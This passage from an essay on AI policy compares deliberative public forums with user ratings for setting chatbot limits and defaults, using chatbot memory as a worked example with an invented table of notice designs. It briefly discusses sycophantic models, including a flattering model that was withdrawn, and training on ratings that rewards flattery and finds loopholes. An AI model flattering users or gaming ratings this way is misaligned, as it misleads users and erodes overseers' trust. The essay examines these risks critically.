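Size doesn't make up for leaving people out, though. Suppose half of a population uses chatbots, and 60% of users but only 40% of non-users favor a rule, a gap like the ones among Americans in 2023. True support is 50%. A consultation that reaches 100 million users will find 60%, with almost no random error. A random sample of 1,500 people will usually land within

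1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,500) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

of the truth. Meta's forums weren't random samples either, but they did include people who had never used a chatbot.

Landemore admits that her first tier would have limited legitimacy because its participants might be unrepresentative. She also cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. A draft written by such models might obscure cultural differences, so she would publish results by region. She adds that a debate among several models would leave more of a record than one model working alone, although a few companies would still control them all.

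The first tier would produce survey opinions, perhaps more considered ones than a poll does, but not deliberated judgments, because people would talk to a chatbot and not to each other. One process in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) goes further by having an AI agent interview a person and then represent her in a discussion with other agents. She doesn't hear the objections raised there, so she has no chance to change her mind.

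AI could also speed up forums without replacing the participants. The Stanford platform's developers suggest in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) that models could draft agendas for experts to vet. They already use AI to prompt groups to consider neglected arguments from the approved briefing, and they want a human to oversee most AI interventions in live discussions. Larger systems would also need a check on flattery, since a facilitator that agrees with everyone won't raise objections the group has missed. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for research on this problem and for judging such systems by the quality of discussion rather than by engagement alone.

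Even a fast process produces answers that go out of date. Chang and colleagues noted in their report on the October 2024 forum that AI had moved beyond chatbots since the previous forum a year earlier, and that people had begun to use agents. A participant who accepted in 2023 that a chatbot could remember her allergy hadn't considered an agent that orders her groceries and tells the shop about the allergy.

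A judgment about AI can become obsolete even if everyone who made it still agrees with it, because the products change. After America in One Room, by contrast, people drifted back toward their earlier opinions although the proposals hadn't changed. General principles seem to last longer than detailed rules. A rule on where to put the notice in an app may become obsolete with the next redesign, but participants favored transparency and user control in 2023, 2024 and 2025, while the products went from chatbots to agents and glasses.

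A fixed date alone is therefore a poor way to decide when a judgment expires. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a decision could bind for two years or until some condition is met, such as a model passing a particular benchmark. For memory, a better condition would be a change in one of the facts participants were given in the briefing. If they were told that only the user sees what the chatbot remembers, and the company now shares memories with other apps, the judgment no longer covers the product.

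### Limits, defaults and choices

The strengths of the two kinds of evidence suggest using deliberated judgments to set the chatbot's limits and defaults, and reactions to guide the company's choices within them. A *limit* is something the chatbot may not do, even if users rate it highly. A *default* is what it does until a user chooses otherwise. The company would also use reactions to identify rules that need another look.

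Ratings are a bad basis for limits because users can't rate what they don't know about, and people who don't use the chatbot can't rate it at all. They are also a poor basis for defaults, since someone who leaves a setting alone may never have opened the menu. But a forum can't test fifty versions of a notice or foresee how a model will misuse a memory.

The company wouldn't need a forum for every limit. Deliberation reversed few of the average opinions in 2023, so a poll would often give the same answer for much less money. A forum is worth paying for when a poll is close, when many people answer "don't know", or when most respondents are unaware of a fact that could change their minds.

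Companies also need to act quickly in emergencies. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, and few people would have wanted it to convene a forum first. A company should therefore be able to tighten a limit immediately. But because tightening can also do harm, as users who lost GPT-4o would say, the change should expire after, say, six months unless a forum confirms it. Loosening a limit should require a forum's approval first.

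### Working it through for memory

The 2023 results support requiring the chatbot to tell users that it draws on past conversations and to let them delete what it keeps. People clearly preferred to be told even before they deliberated, and support for deletion grew in all four countries.

The default setting for memory is less certain. Participants in the 2024 forum preferred to let users actively choose what an agent remembers, but they came from five countries, none of which had taken part in 2023. An American company might provisionally keep memory off until the user chooses, and put the question to an American forum.

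The company can then use ratings to decide how to word and time the notice. It first needs a measurable version of "users must be informed", such as the share of users who know, when asked, that the chatbot keeps their conversations. Suppose a forum has said this share should be at least 90%, and the company tests four versions of the notice, with these invented results.

| Notice | Average rating out of 100 | Users who know about the memory |
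|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 20% |
| Once, at registration | 73 | 55% |
| Whenever the chatbot uses a memory | 71 | 92% |
| With every reply | 64 | 97% |

If R is the rating and K is the share who know, the company should choose the version with

the highest R, provided that K ≥ 90%

which is the third. Ratings alone would have picked no notice at all, and a company that only wanted to look careful might have picked the last version, which irritates people and informs hardly anyone else.

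When the user with the nut allergy asks for a cake recipe in June, the chatbot leaves out the almonds and adds a line saying why, with a button to delete its memory of her allergy. If she taps the thumbs-up, the company learns that this kind of answer works, but ratings can't justify removing the line, however many there are.

User reactions can still justify reviewing the rule. The company might promise a review if more than 10% of users switch memory off within a month, or if complaints about one kind of memory double. It would first look for an ordinary fault, such as the chatbot bringing up an illness in a conversation about holidays. If it found a real tradeoff instead, it would take the question to a new forum and include the ratings in the briefing. Participants would then know the rule's drawbacks for users, which the 2023 participants couldn't have known.

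The sister needs separate protection. The user may be delighted that the chatbot remembers the illness and asks after her, so the problem won't show up in ratings or complaints. Only the audit of missing topics could lead people to consider her interests.

### Objections from the three views

Someone who shares Fishkin's view would worry about what the limits don't mention. A company that trains on ratings within the limits will still get whatever the ratings reward, including flattery. A chatbot could stay within both limits on memory and still use what it remembers to tell a user what she wants to hear. Since no answer would break the rules and she would enjoy them all, nothing would trigger a review. Organizers can add a limit on flattery once they think of it, but training finds loopholes without anyone looking for them, so the organizers will always be behind. This may be the proposal's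 most serious practical weakness. The company would have to check the trained model for harmful patterns as well as count complaints.

Those who trust reactions, like Zuckerberg, could object that the limits would stop people from finding out what they like. Some forum participants have never used the feature they are restricting. If they ban a valuable use, the company can't discover the mistake from ratings, because nobody will have tried it. The company could reduce this risk by letting informed volunteers try a restricted feature for a month and reporting the results to the next forum. That works for companions or for agents with more freedom, but only partly for silent memory, because volunteers who know that the chatbot may silently remember them don't experience it as unaware users would.

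Slovic's research raises a deeper problem, since a rule also shapes the reactions that are supposed to test it. If the company shows a notice for two years, users will get used to it, and some will come to see a chatbot without one as sneaky. Their ratings will then seem to confirm the forum's judgment. If the company had instead launched memory without a notice, the same people might have come to find notices fussy, and their ratings would have confirmed that choice. The forum's judgment isn't a neutral starting point either, because a different briefing might have led it to a different limit.

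Organizers could test how much this matters by running two forums, one with a briefing written by privacy campaigners and the other with a briefing written by developers. They could then set a firm limit only where both forums agree. The company could also randomly vary the default for new users and compare what they choose a year later. If their choices depended mostly on the default they started with, neither their ratings nor their settings would be good evidence that the rule was right.
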